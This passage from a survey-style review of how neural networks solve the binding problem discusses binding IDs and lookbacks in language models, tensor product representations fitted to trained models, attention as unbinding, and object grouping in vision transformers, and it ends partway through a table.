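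Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process, which they call a lookback, through a whole model. The model copies a marker to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside useful content, the payload. The other, the pointer, goes to the later token where the payload is needed. When pointer and address match, attention brings the payload forward.

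Suppose Bob fills a jar with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the characters and objects carry order markers at their own tokens in layers 20–34. By layers 33–38, the drink's token holds copies of these markers alongside the drink's own order marker. The question supplies pointers that match the copies and retrieve the drink's order marker, in effect "the second drink". A further lookback uses that marker to fetch the word "coffee".

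The two lookbacks predict that copying a vector between stories can produce an answer that is wrong for both. Prakash and colleagues ran a second story that reversed the order of the characters and replaced the drinks, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the vector at the colon before the answer from this second run into the original run. Copying at layer 56 or later made the original run produce "tea" in all 80 cases, because the vector already carried the word itself. Copying at layers 34–52 produced "beer", the right answer to neither story. The vector at those layers identified the answer as the first drink, which was beer in the original story, so a probe for "coffee" or "tea" would not have predicted this result.

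Another sign of matching appears in stories that state whether one character can see another. Changing only the sentence about visibility affected the answer in layers 10–23, and changing only the later tokens affected it after layer 31. Between those layers, only making both changes together affected the answer, as one would expect if the pointer and the address have to agree.

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) tested the comparison inside attention heads. In its task, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and an instruction then swaps the contents of R and S. Oh and Demberg located the heads in Gemma-9B that seem to select which position to attend to, and estimated the direction of each binding ID in those heads' queries and keys. They then shifted the queries, the keys or both from one ID to another.

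| What they shifted | Change in attention towards the other ID (log ratio) | Cases in which the most attended ID switched |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 2.66 | 47% |
| Keys | 2.08 | 31% |
| Queries and keys | −0.12 | 12% |
| Random direction | −0.28 | 6% |

The pattern resembles Feng and Steinhardt's exchange. Shifting only the keys or only the queries redirects attention, while shifting both leaves it nearly unchanged. This is the most direct evidence that heads read the markers, but it is clear in only one of the four models. In Gemma-12B the effects were far smaller, and shifting the queries switched the most attended ID less often than a shift in a random direction did. In two Llama models, shifting the queries did little, and shifting both sides did not cancel the effect of shifting the keys. Those heads use information in the keys that looks like binding IDs, but the experiment doesn't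 show that they match it against the same IDs in the query.

Oh and Demberg's results also suggest that the model leaves its original record of the three boxes alone and redirects the search when a question arrives, rather than rewriting the record as soon as it processes the swap instruction. Changing the activation at the end of the instruction had only a local effect, whereas changing the one just before the answer had a stronger effect on questions about every box. To find what is in R, the model in effect replaces R's marker with S's and then retrieves the sock from where the passage first mentioned it. The original markers can therefore remain intact even when they no longer match where things are. In Gemma-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads.

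### Long lists

Most of these experiments used two or three pairs. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used as many as 20 pairs and found that order of mention is no longer reliable in the middle of the list. They describe three mechanisms, which can be distinguished using a single example.

In the original passage, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the model is asked what Tim loves. In a second passage, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the model is asked what Ann loves. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took the vector at the last token of the second run, just before the model retrieves the answer, and pasted it into the original run. The model's answer in the original run then depends on what information the vector carries.

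| Mechanism | What the pasted vector carries | Answer in the original passage |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second person" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |

The lexical mechanism simply finds the fact that contains Ann. The reflexive mechanism is needed because a token can't attend to later tokens. For the question "Who loves tea?", the model can't have copied "tea" to Tim's token, since "Tim" came first. But it can form a pointer to Tim by the time it has read "tea", then retrieve that pointer when it processes the question. To check that the vector carried a pointer and not the answer itself, Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the experiment with an answer, such as "cod", that did not occur in the original passage. The pasted vector did not make the model output that word, although a vector from one layer later did.

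With 20 groups in a small Gemma model, the positional mechanism controlled the answer at the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the other answers fell near the right position, as if position were encoded only roughly. Overlapping markers would have this effect. Suppose each marker has a cosine of 0.8 with its immediate neighbours, and we ignore all the others. In the earlier example, an item at the end of the list, with one neighbour, would then get a weight of 0.73, while an item in the middle, with two, would get 0.58. This calculation shows why positions could be easier to distinguish at the ends of a list, but it doesn't establish that overlap caused the model's results.

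Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of item i:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R].

The three mechanisms point to the items with indices i_P, i_L and i_R. N is a bell curve whose width σ varies with the position, as do the lexical and reflexive weights. Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

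The paper reports 95% agreement between this formula and the model. That figure is an average similarity of 0.95, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the predicted and actual probabilities of the possible answers, not an accuracy, and it comes from one Gemma model on one task. A version of the formula that assumes the model always follows the exact position scored 0.44, lower than the 0.50 for treating all answers as equally likely. Much of the improvement over that version comes from letting the positional signal blur. The bell curve on its own scored about 0.76, averaged over the three places the answer can occupy in its group. The same general mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran all nine on two tasks, and two of them on all ten tasks.

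These results change the view more than they refute it. The model still retrieves an attribute by matching information at the question with information at an earlier token, but that information is not always an abstract marker, since the lexical mechanism uses the name "Ann" itself. Feng and Steinhardt had already found such a case in a multiple-choice task, where an instruction-tuned model wrote an option's letter directly into the vector for the option instead of giving the two a common ID. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) treats lexical and reflexive information as further kinds of tag, alongside order. This keeps the account general but makes it less distinctive, since almost any information that guides attention could count as a tag.

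### Relations and contexts

A single index per pair is not enough when one entity has several attributes. If Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin, both cities share the marker for Jose, so that marker can't distinguish them. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B use something like a grid, with one axis for the entity and another for the relation. If Jose is the second person in the text, Berlin is in the cell for the second person and the second relation.

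Dai and colleagues found the grid with a regression that predicts the two indices from the vectors at the attributes' tokens. A few directions in the middle layers were enough for a near-perfect fit. To test whether the model uses these directions, they asked questions by analogy, such as "Sean to Perm, Jose to?", where Perm is the city where Sean now lives. The example supplies the relation, and "Jose" the entity. When they moved the vector for "Berlin" across the plane, the model favoured "Berlin" most strongly near its original cell and less as it moved away. Shifting the relation index in the example raised the score of the answer in the neighbouring cell. Disturbing the grid's directions lowered accuracy, but disturbing random directions had little effect.

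The grid's location varies by topic. A projection learned from passages about one topic often predicted the indices poorly on another, but it worked better after the researchers added a vector to correct for the change of topic. The passages were also artificial, so it is uncertain how tidy the grid would be in ordinary prose.

A context can need a marker too. A flower may be red in reality but purple in a portrait, and a model that binds both colours to the flower still has to select the one the question is about. The linguist Gilles Fauconnier called such contexts mental spaces, and held that paintings, beliefs, memories and hypotheses all create them in the same way. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) looked for a mechanism common to these contexts in three models of about 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Pythia and Falcon families. They distinguish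 a value slot, which holds the colour, from a router, which selects the context whose colour the model reads.

To find the router, they froze the model and trained a small subspace so that copying the subspace's contents from one run to another changed which colour the model named. In Qwen, a four-dimensional subspace produced the intended change every time. A one-dimensional direction calculated by hand did so 58% of the time, no better than a random direction.

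Steele and colleagues then applied a subspace trained on one kind of context to the others. On a scale where 0 is the result for a random subspace and 1 is the trained subspace's result on its own kind of context, transfer averaged 0.73 in Qwen, 0.89 in Pythia and 0.71 in Falcon. The team had set 0.7 in advance as the threshold for a shared mechanism. All three averages exceed it, but some training runs in Qwen and Falcon fell below it. The evidence therefore supports a largely shared router more strongly than a single router for every context.

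Steele and colleagues do not regard the router as another binding ID. It marks neither the entity nor its place in the order, and accuracy did not fall steadily as the number of contexts for one entity rose from one to four. They also found that a model can use different subspaces to name a colour and to reason from it. In Qwen, exchanging one subspace always changed the reported colour but never changed the conclusion the model drew from the colour by a stated rule. Exchanging another always changed the conclusion and changed the reported colour in 32% of cases. A successful exchange may therefore show that one use of a binding depends on a subspace without showing that every use does.

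### Whether a private marker has a meaning

A binding ID seems strange as an interpretation, because the same marker can go with Alice in one passage and a red square in another, and no word in either passage corresponds to it. A defender of the extrinsic view could say that the marker is mere bookkeeping with no meaning, and that any meaning in the model's answer comes from "France", a label that people supplied.

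The marker works like the number on a cloakroom ticket, which doesn't describe the coat and matters only because the coat's hanger has the same number. If two customers' numbers were swapped on both the tickets and the hangers, everyone would still get the right coat. The double exchange in Feng and Steinhardt's experiment likewise leaves the network's answers unchanged, so the marker meets Ma and Kanai's renaming condition. This makes the marker an unusually good case for intrinsic interpretation, as does the fact that its interpretation doesn't require defending a word such as "red", because "goes with that one" fully describes what later layers do with it.

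Marker matching offers little support for the hope that intrinsic interpretation will also reveal content. We can't tell from two matching markers that one token is about a colour and the other about a shape, and we may not even be able to tell that the passage relates them. When Dai and colleagues in 2024 rewrote their passages so that the objects and boxes were scattered, with no object in any box, the correlation between the order values of an object and its nominal box fell only slightly. The marker therefore mostly records that the two came at the same place in the order, and the rest of the model has to establish that one contains the other.

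The objection's premise is also too strong, since the markers do have some meaning in terms of the input. An observer can describe many of them as "first" or "second", and in the grid, relations with similar meanings have similar representations. It is still uncertain whether the network uses order for anything beyond keeping the items distinct. A scale is a convenient source of distinct markers even if their order is never used. One test would be to shift a box's marker and then ask the network which box the passage mentioned first. If the answer changed, the network would be using the marker as a record of order. If the shift changed only the contents the network reports for the box, the order would be our description of a marker that the network uses only for matching.

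## The view that binding is a product of roles and fillers

A network can record in a single vector which feature goes with which place in a scene by multiplying each feature by a vector for its place and adding up the products. The sum depends on the pairing, which would be lost if the network added the place vectors to the features instead. On this view, bound pairs have a known algebraic form, which an observer can use to find them inside a single activation.

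A role is a place in a structure, and a filler is what occupies it. In "the doctor treated the lawyer", the doctor fills the role of agent. In the scenes with coloured shapes, we can treat the shapes as roles and the colours as their fillers.

### Multiplying instead of adding

The form is the tensor product representation, which Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, introduced as a way for neural networks to represent sentences, lists and other symbolic structures. To bind a filler vector f to a role vector r, we multiply every entry of f by every entry of r. The results form a matrix, f rᵀ, with a row for each entry of f and a column for each entry of r. The representation of a whole structure is the sum over its pairs:

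M = f₁r₁ᵀ + f₂r₂ᵀ + …

Let red = (1, 0), blue = (0, 1), square = (1, 0) and circle = (0, 1). Red and square can have the same numbers because fillers determine the rows and roles the columns. With a semicolon marking the start of a new row, the two scenes are

red squareᵀ + blue circleᵀ = [1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [1 0; 0 1]

blue squareᵀ + red circleᵀ = [0 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 0] = [0 1; 1 0].

The first scene gives the identity matrix, and the swapped scene gives the matrix with its ones off the diagonal. To find the colour of the square, we multiply the matrix by the vector for square, a step called unbinding. This gives (1, 0), or red, for the first scene and (0, 1), or blue, for the second.

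Reading the two matrices row by row gives (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0), which is the code with one direction per combination. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) shows that such local codes are special cases of the tensor product. In general, though, the vectors need not lie along single axes, and every pair that contains red is built from the same vector for red. The vectors for purple and for triangle therefore determine how the code represents a purple triangle. This answers much of the objection from Greff and colleagues that a separate feature for each combination has no common format.

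Unbinding becomes less clean when roles overlap. Suppose the vectors for square and circle have length 1 and a dot product of 0.2. For the first scene,

M square = red (square · square) + blue (circle · square) = red + 0.2 blue.

The unwanted 0.2 blue is crosstalk. It does little harm with two objects, since red is still five times as strong. But if the scene has five other objects, all blue, and each of their roles has a dot product of 0.2 with square, the blue terms add up to 1 and the reading contains as much blue as red.

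A better choice of reading vector removes the crosstalk. For two objects, let u = (square − 0.2 circle)/0.96. Its dot product is 1 with square and 0 with circle, so M u is exactly red. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, note that such vectors exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least as many dimensions as roles. With more roles than dimensions, some crosstalk is unavoidable. Smolensky calls the result graceful saturation because accuracy declines gradually as the structure grows.

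Size is a bigger problem. Fillers and roles of 100 dimensions each produce a matrix of 10,000 numbers, and binding the result to another role of 100 dimensions produces a million. Vector symbolic architectures, a family of related codes, keep the result at a fixed size and accept some noise in return. Some of them multiply the two vectors entry by entry. If every entry is 1 or −1, multiplying by the role twice restores the filler, because each role entry squared is 1. For two objects, with ∘ for entry-by-entry multiplication,

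(red ∘ square + blue ∘ circle) ∘ square = red + blue ∘ circle ∘ square.

The last term resembles a random vector. With 1,000 random entries per vector, the dot product of this result with red is about 1,000, give or take 32, while its dot product with blue is about 0, give or take 45. We can therefore identify red by comparing the result with a list of known colours. With 100 pairs in the sum, the noise grows to more than 300, and mistakes become likely if the list is long.

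### Fitting the form to trained networks

*GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Knittel, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find such a code in a trained language model, mostly by examining its weights. It treated multiplication by a matrix as the binding operation, so that in Mc₁ + c₂ the matrix marks c₁ as the first member of a pair. Knittel and colleagues found that the word embeddings of GPT-2 small are nearly orthogonal, as are the vectors that make up its attention matrices. They tried to reconstruct the input weights of neurons as plain sums of word embeddings and attention outputs. For more than 80% of first-layer neurons, the sum had a cosine of at least 0.5 with the real weights. In the middle layers, where the sums could also include the outputs of earlier MLP layers, 30–50% of neurons had a cosine of at least 0.3.

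A cosine of 0.5 accounts for only 25% of a weight vector's squared length, and a cosine of 0.3 for only 9%. The sums are evidence of addition, which nobody disputes. Nearly orthogonal matrices would make binding possible, but they don't show that GPT-2 uses them to record any pairs.

Othello allows a more direct test. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) studies OthelloGPT, an eight-layer transformer trained only to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves. Earlier researchers had found that linear probes could read the whole board from its activations. These probes use 192 separate directions, one for each of the 64 squares in each of three states (empty, holding the current player's piece, or holding the opponent's piece).

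Lee and colleagues treated squares as roles and the three states as fillers. Their probe learns a vector r for each square, a vector f for each state and a linear map that turns the activation into a matrix B. It scores each pairing of a square and a state as rᵀBf. They also used singular value decomposition to reduce the linear probes' 192 directions to fewer dimensions, to check whether any compression of those probes would do as well.

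| Probe | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 192 directions | 98,304 | 99% |
| Tensor product, 52 dimensions for squares and 2 for states | 56,582 | 99% |
| Linear, compressed to 80 dimensions | about 56,000 | 85% |
| Linear, compressed to 120 dimensions | about 84,000 | 99% |

The comparison somewhat favours the tensor-product probe. Lee and colleagues trained it to classify squares, whereas the decomposition only approximates the weights of existing probes. The tensor-product probe also reads 52 × 2 = 104 dimensions of the activation, not 80. Its advantage is that it describes those dimensions with fewer parameters, because it uses the same state vectors for every square.

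The vectors the probe learned for the squares also reflect the layout of the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explains 54% of the variance in the similarity of their vectors. As a control, Lee and colleagues trained the same probe on artificial activations that gave each square–state pair a random vector, and the figure fell to 24%. With random boards, it was 3%. So the probe and the statistics of the game account for some of the layout, but not all of it.

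Two works from August 2026 extend the approach to language models. In the first, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, rebuilt activations from the input instead of reading labels out of them. They chose a set of roles, then learned filler vectors, role vectors and a linear map so that

W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

came as close as possible to the real activation. Here ⊗ is the tensor product, and W reshapes and compresses the matrix into a vector of the right length. They then replaced the real activation with the fitted one and checked whether the output was still correct.

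They began with small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the fitted encodings gave completely correct outputs at least 97% of the time, on average, for every combination of task and architecture. When every letter had the same role, which amounts to adding without binding, the fit was poor except for networks trained to sort the letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. A scheme with 729 roles, based on each letter's neighbours, did worse than the one with 21 positions, so the number of parameters doesn't explain these results.

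McCoy and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. They replaced the activations for the variable part of the input at every layer. With task-specific roles, such as "adjective of the object", accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own. Under this scheme, each token's vector holds the token itself and all earlier ones, each in its role. Schemes with only one role-filler pair per vector did worse, which suggests that single residual-stream vectors hold several pairs.

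The researchers also edited individual role-filler pairs. For example, GPT-OSS had to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. The researchers subtracted the fitted vector for "polite" as the object's adjective and added the one for "polite" as the subject's adjective, at every token and layer where their analysis predicted a change. The model then answered as if the economists had been polite. Such edits to adjectives succeeded 98% of the time, and 31 kinds of edit averaged 90%. Editing only the moved word's own token worked much less well, although editing a single token was nearly enough to replace one word with another. A word's role therefore seems to be recorded across more tokens than its identity.

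In the second work, Zhang and McCoy fitted the same form to sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", using the activation at the full stop. The fits explained over 60% of the variance in three language models and over 90% in three embedding models, which turn a text into one vector. From a single fit, they could build linear probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patches that performed about as well as the usual versions. For example, the patches they built to change the subject of a sentence had almost the same effects as activations copied from a second run, with correlations above 0.999 across layers and tokens.

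### What a good fit shows

Part of this success would follow from a much weaker claim. Even if an activation were just a sum with one arbitrary vector for each pair, so that "actor as subject" and "actor as object" were unrelated, a tensor product could fit it perfectly. The filler and role vectors would only need enough dimensions for W to send each product to any vector. For their patching experiments, Zhang and McCoy used 128 dimensions for 82 words and 4 dimensions for 3 roles, which is enough. The close match therefore supports a sum over pairs, but it can't show that each pair has two reusable parts. Lee and colleagues make a similar point about their own probe, which merely rearranges the linear probes when it has 64 dimensions for the squares, so they based most of their analysis on the compressed version.

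As a better test, McCoy and colleagues withheld some pairs, such as the letter C in third position, from the fit's training data and then tested the fit on lists that contained them. If pairs have unrelated vectors, the fit has no basis for predicting a new one. The best it could do with n unfamiliar pairs is to assign the leftover fillers to the leftover roles at random, which is right 1 time in n!. The fits clearly beat this baseline for almost every network, with the exceptions of arithmetic in GPT-OSS and one of the small transformers. This is the strongest evidence for the product form because it tests what distinguishes that form from a list of separate pair features.

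The networks themselves had seen the withheld pairs in training, so the result shows that their codes for familiar pairs follow a common pattern. It does not show that the networks could bind a pair they had never encountered. McCoy and colleagues suggest this may be why networks with such orderly representations still often fail on new combinations.

Another weakness of replacing whole activations is that the researchers supply the correct words and roles. In one experiment, a separate decoder correctly reconstructed complex sentences from GPT-OSS's activation at the full stop 71% of the time with real activations and 96% of the time with fitted ones. McCoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the network follows the product form only approximately, while the fit follows it exactly. They may be right, but the fit can also restore information that the real activation had partly lost, and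 they acknowledge that a successful fit may contain more than the network does. Edits to real activations are less prone to this problem because they leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

Even successful edits don't identify a single formula. In OthelloGPT, edits based on the linear probes changed the predicted moves about as reliably as edits based on tensor products. So did edits based on a version that splits each square into a row and a column and multiplies three vectors instead of two. McCoy and colleagues point out that all the major vector symbolic architectures are special cases of the form they fitted, so a good fit doesn't show which one a network uses, if any.

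None of these researchers claims that the networks compute tensor products. McCoy and colleagues compare themselves to a biologist who describes a feather without explaining how it grows, and Lee and colleagues deny having shown that OthelloGPT has separate components for squares and states. The evidence supports the more modest view that activations contain a distinct contribution from each filler in its role, that these contributions follow a pattern that extends to other filler-role pairs, and that changing a contribution changes the output accordingly. The multiplication may be only our way of describing that pattern rather than something the networks do.

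### When a linear probe is enough

A linear probe can read a binding stored as a product if the question is fixed. To test whether the square is red, we calculate redᵀ M square, which is a sum over all the entries of M, each weighted by one entry of red times one entry of square. Both vectors are fixed, so the weights are fixed too, and the probe can learn them. In the worked example, the probe reads the top left entry, which is 1 in the first scene and 0 in the swapped one. The Othello probe's score is also linear in the activation, although the probe multiplies two sets of learned vectors to compute it. For the same reason, a later layer can read the filler of a fixed role with an ordinary weight matrix.

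Reading a role without knowing its filler can be harder. Suppose the two fillers are the numbers 1 and −1, and the roles are the vectors agent = (1, 0) and patient = (0, 1). The products are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) for agents, and (0, 1) and (0, −1) for patients. No straight line separates the agents from the patients, but the quadratic expression x² − y² is 1 for every agent and −1 for every patient. A linear probe can succeed if the fillers have something in common. For example, if red = (1, 0) and blue = (0, 1), adding the two rows of a single object's matrix gives its shape, whatever its colour.

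For this reason, *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin et al., 2026) included a quadratic probe in its tests of how language models represent agents and patients. In the full residual stream, however, linear probes identified the role almost perfectly in three models, even for pairs of entities absent from the probes' training data. This could mean that the models store the role as a feature in its own right or that the fillers share a component, and a probe's accuracy doesn't distinguish the two.

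A linear probe also fails when colour and shape are stored side by side and the question depends on their combination, as with Olah's unit for black circles and white triangles. A probe that succeeds here must form the product itself, so its success doesn't show that the network had already formed it.

A bilinear probe is needed when the two things to be matched are in different vectors and both can vary. It scores a subject s and an object o as sᵀRo, where R is a matrix for the relation between them. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) used such probes to study the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". In a model that did not have this problem, the probe's accuracy rose sharply in the middle layers.

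### Attention as unbinding

Transformers have a bilinear operation, the dot product between a query and a key. *Attention as Binding* (Dhayalkar, 2026) proposes that attention is an approximate vector symbolic architecture. In this account, keys are roles, values (the content that a head copies) are fillers, and a query retrieves the filler whose role it matches. Adding the results to the residual stream then corresponds to adding up bound pairs.

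The algebra is exact if we leave out the softmax. A head with query q, keys k and values v would then output

(q · k₁)v₁ + (q · k₂)v₂ + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …)q.

The bracket on the right is a tensor product representation, and multiplying it by q is unbinding. The softmax reduces crosstalk, as in the earlier example of overlapping markers. If the scale is again 5 and two keys have a dot product of 0.2, the wrong value gets less than 2% of the weight.

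Dhayalkar says that the analogy works best when keys are nearly orthogonal, each query attends to only a few tokens, and normalisation keeps the geometry consistent. The paper also lists ways in which real models depart from it:

- Learned embeddings and keys are not perfectly orthogonal.
- One head often serves several functions, which causes interference.
- Attention may be spread over many tokens, so that separate bindings blur.
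- Mixing across layers entangles roles with fillers.

These departures are matters of degree, and Dhayalkar proposes ways to measure them, such as inserting artificial role–filler pairs and testing how well a probe recovers the fillers. The paper is a conceptual synthesis and doesn't report such measurements.

A more basic difficulty is that the head's output is a weighted sum of values, without their keys. If a head attends equally to a red square and a blue circle at separate tokens, and the values carry only colour, it adds half of red and half of blue to the stream. The added vector doesn't encode which colour belongs to which shape, even though the head used roles to find the colours. Attention can therefore unbind fillers from their roles without writing a bound representation to the stream.

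The analogy also assumes that features are already bound within each token's vector. An ordinary transformer never explicitly computes the matrix in the bracket. A key is paired with a value only because the head computes both from the same token's vector. If that vector is a plain sum of the features of a red square and a blue circle, its key mixes square with circle, its value mixes red with blue, and no query can retrieve one shape's color without the other's.

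## The view that separate tokens keep objects apart

A network loses the pairing of colours with shapes when it adds two objects together in one vector, so the pairing should survive if each object has a vector to itself. Transformers keep one vector per token, and on this view that is enough to avoid most of the binding problem. Take the earlier axes for red, blue, square and circle, and suppose that one token describes each object:

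red square, blue circle: (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 1)

blue square, red circle: (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1).

The pairs of vectors differ, even though each pair adds up to (1, 1, 1, 1). As long as no layer adds the two tokens' vectors together, features in the same vector belong to the same object, and the network needs no marker or product to record which features go together.

The idea suits vision transformers best. They cut an image into a grid of small square patches, treat each patch as a token, add a vector for its position, and let every patch attend to every other. But patches don't correspond neatly to objects. A dog may cover dozens of patches, so the network has to record that they belong to the same object, and a model that describes a whole scene may have to combine all its patches into one vector.

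### Whether there is a problem to solve

Scholte and de Haan (2025), in *Beyond binding*, argue that the binding problem may be an artefact of how neuroscientists have described vision. The traditional account assigns colour, motion and shape to separate, specialised brain areas, so the brain would have to recombine them. Scholte and de Haan reject this premise because neurons and brain regions usually respond to several features at once. In a study of more than 300 stroke patients, their group tested eight visual features and found no consistent link between trouble with one feature and damage to a particular region, not even between colour and area V4. The study did confirm that damage to early visual areas causes gaps in the visual field, so its methods could detect links between visual deficits and the location of damage.

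Scholte and de Haan cite deep neural networks as further evidence. They say that an object's features stay connected from layer to layer in these networks, so nothing has to rejoin them. The network also doesn't have to represent every conceivable combination of features, because natural images contain a limited range of them. Fruits and leaves, for example, have certain colours together with certain textures. Scholte and de Haan explain illusory conjunctions in the same way. They say people make these errors mainly when an experimenter briefly shows them arbitrary combinations, which lack the regularities that vision normally relies on.

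This is a good argument against one reason for expecting a binding problem, but the problem doesn't depend on separate brain areas. A neuron that adds up the evidence for red and for square over a whole scene responds to two features, but its response is 2 both for a red square with a blue circle and for a blue square with a red circle. To distinguish the scenes, the neuron would have to respond only when red and square occur in the same place, which would make it a detector for that combination. Evidence that neurons respond to several features therefore doesn't show whether they preserve the pairing.

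Natural regularities also help less when the pairing is arbitrary. For example, general facts about cars don't predict which of three parked cars is blue. Scholte and de Haan also concede that because the networks keep features tied to the input, they can't maintain a stable representation of an object that disappears behind another.

### Which patches go together

In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision transformers record that two patches belong to the same object. They took pairs of patch vectors, x and y, from photographs with labelled objects and trained probes to distinguish same-object pairs from the rest.

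A linear probe is badly suited to telling whether two patches belong to the same object, because it scores each patch separately and adds the scores. If patches of one object score a and patches of another score b, same-object pairs total 2a or 2b, and a mixed pair totals a + b. Since a + b is halfway between 2a and 2b, no threshold can separate the mixed pair from both same-object pairs. A quadratic probe instead computes xᵀWy for patches x and y, where W is a learned matrix. In effect, it projects both patches into a smaller space and takes the dot product of the projections, which is large if they match.

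The quadratic probe did much better than the linear one. The table gives its accuracy at the best layer of four large models.

| Model | What its training rewards | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Consistent representations of different views of an image | 90.2% |
| Supervised transformer | Naming the main object | 84.2% |
| CLIP | Matching images to captions | 82.9% |
| Masked autoencoder | Filling in missing patches | 76.3% |

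Always answering "different" would score 72.6%, and a threshold on the distance between the two patch vectors scored 77.2% on DINOv2-Large. The quadratic probe also beat probes that first assigned each patch to a category, so the signal includes more than object category.

The differences between models suggest that training matters, but the reasons are uncertain. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues matched the three lower figures to models differently than in the published version. They reported 82.9% for the masked autoencoder and 76.3% for the supervised transformer, and explained why filling in missing patches should teach a model to group them. The published version reverses the ranking of these two models and drops that explanation.

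To see what the signal looks like, Li and colleagues made an image with four copies of the same red car and subtracted the patch vectors of one copy from the corresponding vectors of the others. The differences formed three separate clusters in three dimensions, one for each of the other cars. Feng and Steinhardt isolated binding IDs in a similar way, by subtracting vectors so that the content cancels out. But the cars also differ in position, and Li and colleagues prove that only position lets attention treat identical patches differently. The signal that separates the four cars could therefore be little more than a record of their positions.

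Results from later layers fit this reading. In a similar image with two identical cars, the probe could distinguish the cars in the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, but by the last layer it mostly classified their patches as parts of one object. Position information also declined sharply near the end of the network. Separate tokens therefore don't guarantee that objects stay separate, because attention keeps mixing the tokens' contents and the network may discard the information that distinguished the objects.

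Li and colleagues then took the part of each patch vector that the probe reads at layer 18, and either shuffled it among the patches of an image or moved it towards the average for the object that the patch belongs to. They measured how well the regions marked out by a newly trained readout overlapped with the true ones, both for categories (all the cars) and for individual objects (each car). They also measured the model's loss on its original training task.

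| Change at layer 18 | Overlap, categories | Overlap, individual objects | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 35.1% | 0.618 |
| Half the patches shuffled | 41.0% | 31.4% | 0.659 |
| All patches shuffled | 39.2% | 28.2% | 0.675 |
| Moved halfway to the object's average | 44.9% | 36.4% | – |
| Replaced by the object's average | 43.6% | 37.0% | – |

Shuffling hurt performance on individual objects more than on categories. Moving halfway to the object averages helped with both, but full replacement helped only with individual objects. One would expect this pattern from a signal about which patches belong to the same object. The rise in training loss is better evidence that the network uses the signal, because it involves no new readout, but shuffling any part of the vectors might raise the loss. Attention weights in the next layer were only weakly correlated with the probe's scores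 (0.16 and 0.20 in two middle layers). Li and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

Gestalt psychologists held that people group elements that lie on a smooth contour. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) tested whether seven vision transformers use the same cue to group patches. They trained the quadratic probe on images containing two identical blobs, so that it could not use colour or shape to tell which blob a patch came from. They then broke the contours by rotating each patch or rearranging the patches within a blob. Accuracy was regularly higher for intact blobs, but it stayed far above the 50.1% baseline for broken ones. Continuity therefore contributes to the signal alongside other cues, such as nearness. This test cannot easily measure how much continuity contributes, because the probe was trained only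 on intact blobs and might do worse on any unfamiliar image.

Tartaglini and Lepori also found attention heads that respond to continuity. They slid one patch of a blob's edge out of line and compared the attention it received from its neighbours with the attention a rotated patch of the same pixels received. In some heads, mostly in the first four layers, attention peaked when the edge lined up. Replacing the output of the five most sensitive heads with its average lowered the probe's accuracy more for intact blobs than for broken ones, often more selectively than replacing random heads did. This suggests that these heads help build the signal, but a drop in the probe's accuracy doesn't show that later layers rely on it.

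### When one vector must hold the whole scene

Separate tokens can't keep objects apart when a single vector has to describe several of them. Some sentences require this of one word's vector, and many vision transformers do it by design. They use a summary token that corresponds to no patch and collects information from all the patches through attention. CLIP, for instance, is trained by comparing one vector for the whole image with one for the caption.

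Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured how much of the pairing such a vector retains. They describe a scene by two lists of ones and zeros. The feature code F has an entry for each feature and shows which ones are present. The object code O has an entry for each possible combination and shows which of those are present. With the entries of O in the order red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle, the two familiar scenes are:

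| Scene | F | O |
|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Blue square, red circle | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) |

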